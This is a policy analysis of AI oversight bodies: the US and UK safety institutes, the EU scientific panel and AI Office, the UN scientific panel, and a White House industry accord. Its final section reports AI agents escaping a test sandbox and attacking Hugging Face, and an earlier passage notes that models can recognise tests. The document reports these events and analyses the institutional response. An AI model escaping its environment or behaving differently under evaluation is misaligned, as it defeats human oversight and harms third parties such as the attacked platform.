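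None of these bills was law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to investigate AI companies and the administration, and reports that Trahan may go ahead with a stricter bill without Obernolte. If Congress does not pass H.R. 9363 before the new members take their seats in January, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even if it passes, the law alone would not secure the centre. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, still has its founding law but has had no money since 1995.

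### Why the comparison cannot isolate money

AISI has more money than the American centre and has achieved more, but the two differ in too many other ways to conclude that money is the reason. AISI has had access to the prime minister since its first months and has continued to publish. In 2026 the American centre lost two directors and largely lost its permission to publish. Unlike AISI, it tests its own country's most valuable companies, so its findings have more political opponents.

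It is also unclear whether the Taskforce's influence came from its large budget. Sunak gave it £100 million because he already cared about AI safety, and the same interest gave Hogarth direct access to him. The prime minister's attention could therefore have produced both the budget and the influence. Higher standing might also bring more money in the United States, as supporters of the move to the White House hope.

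The American centre's own history is slightly more informative than the comparison with Britain, because Congress gave it the same amount of money in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. It published a model evaluation in May 2026 and was ordered to stop in June, with no change in its budget. A shortage of money cannot explain the halt or Burns's removal after four days, though it could well explain why the centre is credited with finding fewer vulnerabilities, since that work takes people and computing time.

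Neither government regularly publishes the figures that would provide better evidence, such as how many models each centre tested before release, how long each test took, and how often a developer changed a model as a result. If Congress gave the American centre the extra $16 million in the president's request and officials let it report those figures, comparing its results before and after the increase would show more about how much funding matters than comparing it with the British centre does.

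## Expert panels on AI in the European Union, the United Nations and the White House accord

The European Union and the United Nations have both set up part-time panels of experts on advanced AI. The EU's panel has 60 members and advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. The UN's panel has 40 members and reports to every member state. In the United States, six companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that assigns oversight of each company's safety controls to a committee of its own board.

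| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | Board committees under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | European Commission, after an open call | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Each company's board |
| Meetings | No fixed interval | As needed for a yearly report | First due by 31 January 2027 |
| Staff | AI Office and the Commission's research centre | UN technology office, helped by two UN agencies | The company's internal team and an outside auditor |
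| Money | Pay only for tasks the AI Office requests, plus expenses | No figure in the UN's guide to the panel | The company pays |
| Access to company records | Through the AI Office, which may refuse | No right of access | Whatever the board demands |
| Who must respond | AI Office, within two weeks | Nobody | The company's managers |

### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Commission issued the panel's founding rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), on 7 March 2025. It invited applications that June and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Announcing the members took 451 days from the date of the rules, almost as long as the 483 days the US biosecurity board took to hold its first meeting.

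The AI Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission's full powers to investigate them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during that year. However, the panel had no members for ten of those twelve months.

A *qualified alert* is a reasoned warning to the AI Office that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level, or is capable enough to need the Act's stricter duties. Members can prepare one at any time without being asked, but a majority of the panel must approve it, which means 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The regulation allows voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal generally passes unless members object by a deadline, so an alert need not wait for a meeting.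 The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If the panel approved an alert two weeks after members noticed a hazard, the Office would have to decide within about a month of the hazard being noticed.

The two-week deadline starts only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information first, much as Frances Kelsey did with the thalidomide application. Under Article 90 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert but does not have to. The Office must give reasons if it refuses to obtain documents for the panel, but not when it closes an alert. The Office pays panel members only for tasks it has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they write on their own initiative.

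Access to evidence is even more restricted. The member in charge of a task can request a company's records only with the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office may refuse. If it agrees, only that member and two contributors may read what the company sends. So at least 28 of the 31 members who approve an alert may not have seen the best evidence for it. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it probably makes careful experts reluctant to vote for an alert that depends on confidential documents.

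The panel does not seem to have used this power yet. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no alert, only a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, how far people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The panel may have issued an alert that was never published, since the regulation does not clearly require publication. Or members may have seen little point in alerting the AI Office to incidents it already knew about.

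The panel's members have the expertise to find hazards that the Office has missed, but they are in high demand. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*.

### The AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to supervise general-purpose models. It can demand information, require access to a model, order safety measures, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

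The unit that oversees the most capable models is small for its job. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the unit has about 35 of the AI Office's roughly 145 staff, and that the work probably needs more than 150 people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit's staff at 36, and tportal puts it at 37.

AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the European Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office. They are probably the same officials *The New York Times* counted in late September, when it still put the AI safety unit at only about 40 people, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

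Hiring is slow because the EU cannot match AI companies' salaries. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so the director of the whole AI Office also ran it. The official who took over in January 2026 had worked on telecoms policy and had no direct experience of AI safety.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, 27 days after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets, one to developers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release, and the other to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. A month was quick for a new regulator, but the copyright requests must have taken some staff time.

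Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dagens PS that headlines should not decide enforcement, and that the Commission must resist putting all its resources into hacking and loss of control. Her concern is reasonable because the Act covers many other risks, but a unit with about a quarter of the staff it needs cannot cover them all well. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), calls for the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about test results and computing power, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

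The Office must also consider how the US government would react to a fine or a ban. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business. The Office's legal powers give it less influence if using them could start a trade dispute.

### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. When it voted on the panel's members in February 2026, however, the United States and Paraguay voted against them, while 117 countries, including China and Russia, voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Secretary-General had picked the 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, with at most two of any nationality. Members serve for three years.

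The UN panel's main task is to write a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and publish short briefs on any subject at any time. The UN's guide to the panel describes a secretariat run by the UN's technology office with help from its telecommunications agency and UNESCO, but gives no budget or staff size. UN officials do not review the findings. The panel cannot demand information from companies, and governments do not have to respond to it.

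The members worked quickly at first. They met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and published the United Nations' 59-page *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, 120 days later, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva the following week. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the panel concluded that the benefits of AI would not be shared fairly unless governments invested in infrastructure, skills and cooperation.

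The UN panel's yearly report is meant mainly to give all countries the same evidence at the same time, though it cannot keep up with models that improve every month. Countries that distrust one another also distrust one another's experts, and many have no testing centre of their own. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and no single government can veto their findings, whereas any state can block an agreement in the biological weapons talks. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, uses the word "consensus" in its headline, a small sign that the report may be taken seriously in China as well as in the West.

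The best precedent for an expert panel on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its full assessments take years, but the first, in 1990, gave governments an agreed account of the science, and two years later they signed the UN climate convention. Agreement on the facts made negotiation easier but didn't make anyone act, and emissions kept rising for decades.

AI is a harder subject for such a panel because an agreed statement of what models can do soon goes out of date. Findings about who benefits from AI, or why safety tests are unreliable, should last longer. The American vote against the panel is a bigger obstacle, because most of the leading developers are American. Some governments apparently want more than a panel that only writes reports. Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and the EU supports the idea.

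### The White House accord

In early August 2026 there were signs that the American government might go further. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) mentioned a report that the White House might consider an independent regulator for AI models, and a call from the head of Google DeepMind for a dedicated oversight body. Eight weeks later, the administration chose a one-page voluntary accord instead. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

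Each company that signed the accord promised to have internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them out of computer systems they should not enter, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. An internal team and an independent outside auditor are each to check that the controls work and report to a committee of the board. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* reported.

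Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January to review its compliance. The committee's members will be directors of the company they are watching. Their first meeting may come 124 days after the signing, or about one doubling time.

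The accord's design resembles the way American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and outside auditors, and a committee of the board. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 that required much of this system at publicly traded companies and created a public board to inspect the auditors. The accord has no such legal duties or inspectors. Financial auditors also have detailed accounting standards to check against, whereas the AI companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for their own minimum standards.

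Even so, a board committee has some advantages over the public panels. It can ask to see anything in the company and, if the rest of the board supports it, make managers stop a project the same day. It does not have to prove that a law applies. But directors answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is late. The fuller summary in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* says the auditor's findings go to the committee, but it does not mention a duty to publish them or send them to the government. Outsiders may never learn that a committee received a serious warning or how the committee responded.

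### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two of the signatories had already promised closer scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. These evaluators should be able to see how a company trains and tests a model as well as the finished product.

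Neither pledge is backed by law, so a company can end the access it has granted. It can also limit what evaluators see or publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report on its research. A nuclear plant's owner, by contrast, cannot send a resident inspector away. Reputation offers some protection, because a company that expelled its evaluators would attract suspicion if they were free to say what had happened.

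European law offers a partial safeguard. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that the AI Act requires makers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company that dismissed all its evaluators could be breaking the law in Europe, but it could still replace demanding evaluators with more lenient ones.

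Even good access may not be enough for effective oversight. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six oversight arrangements, from software that advises judges on sentencing to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Courts could end the secrecy around sentencing software by ordering its owner to disclose how it works. But Rost argues that even full access to a recent AI model's internal parameters and training records would not be enough, because such models can recognise tests. He rated all six cases himself and offers the pattern he found as a hypothesis. The most capable AI also tends to be overseen by the weakest institutions, and he acknowledges that his sample cannot separate the effect of the AI's capability from that of institutional weakness.

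### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, a large group of AI agents escaped their restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Because its dates are known, the event is useful for testing whether the public bodies kept pace with the technology.

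| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 7 |
| 31 July | Commission officials say OpenAI told them before going public | 18 |
| 2 August | The AI Office's powers begin | 20 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | 44 |
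| 29 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests | 47 |
| 9 October | The EU's scientific panel holds its special meeting | 88 |
| 6 November | The Commission sends specific questions about the incidents | 116 |

None of the public bodies in this section discovered the attack on its own, though the Commission came closest. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes an official who said both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. For OpenAI, the incident must mean its own part in the attack, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. The Commission therefore probably heard from OpenAI on or after 20 July, at least a week after the attack ended.

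The Commission would not have learned of the attack much sooner under a stricter reporting duty, because OpenAI itself took a week after the attack to identify its agents. Virkkunen said in November that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A regulator that relies on company reports can learn of an incident only after the company does, so requiring better monitoring may save more time than shortening the reporting deadline.

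The Commission could do little with what it learned in July except ask questions, because its powers would not take effect for about two weeks. Even after 2 August, its authority was uncertain. *The New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk, said the attack fell into a murky area because the AI Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Commission evidently thinks it has some authority, since it has questioned both companies. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, the law does not cover the period when a developer knows least about what a new model can do.

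The Act's drafters had apparently not expected incidents like this one. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz warned in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents assumed a single system and a single event. That guidance covers a different part of the Act, on AI in high-risk settings such as power grids, but hundreds of agents acting together would not fit its assumptions either.

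The scientific panel could have made the Commission act faster. If members had approved an alert within a week of OpenAI's discovery, the AI Office would have had to decide by about 10 August, when its powers were already in force. The Commission sent its specific questions 88 days after that. An alert would have given officials their only deadline, but the gain might have been less than 88 days, since the same few dozen officials would have had to handle the alert and the same legal doubts would have remained.

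The UN panel published its report ten days before the attack began, and its next yearly report is not due until 2027. The panel could write a brief on the attack sooner, but only from what OpenAI and the investigators chose to publish. Such a brief might still help if governments disagreed about what had happened.

The accord was reached 78 days after the attack, but its internal controls address this danger more directly than the public panels can. The attack lasted three days at most, so only people who were watching the agents could have stopped it. A board committee would have met too late to do that, but it could have made OpenAI change its tests afterwards without any dispute over whether the AI Act applied.

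The private investigators METR and Redwood, working with OpenAI's cooperation, published the fullest early account three days before the AI Office sent its first formal request. In November Virkkunen said that the Commission had received the companies' incident reports but still lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press.
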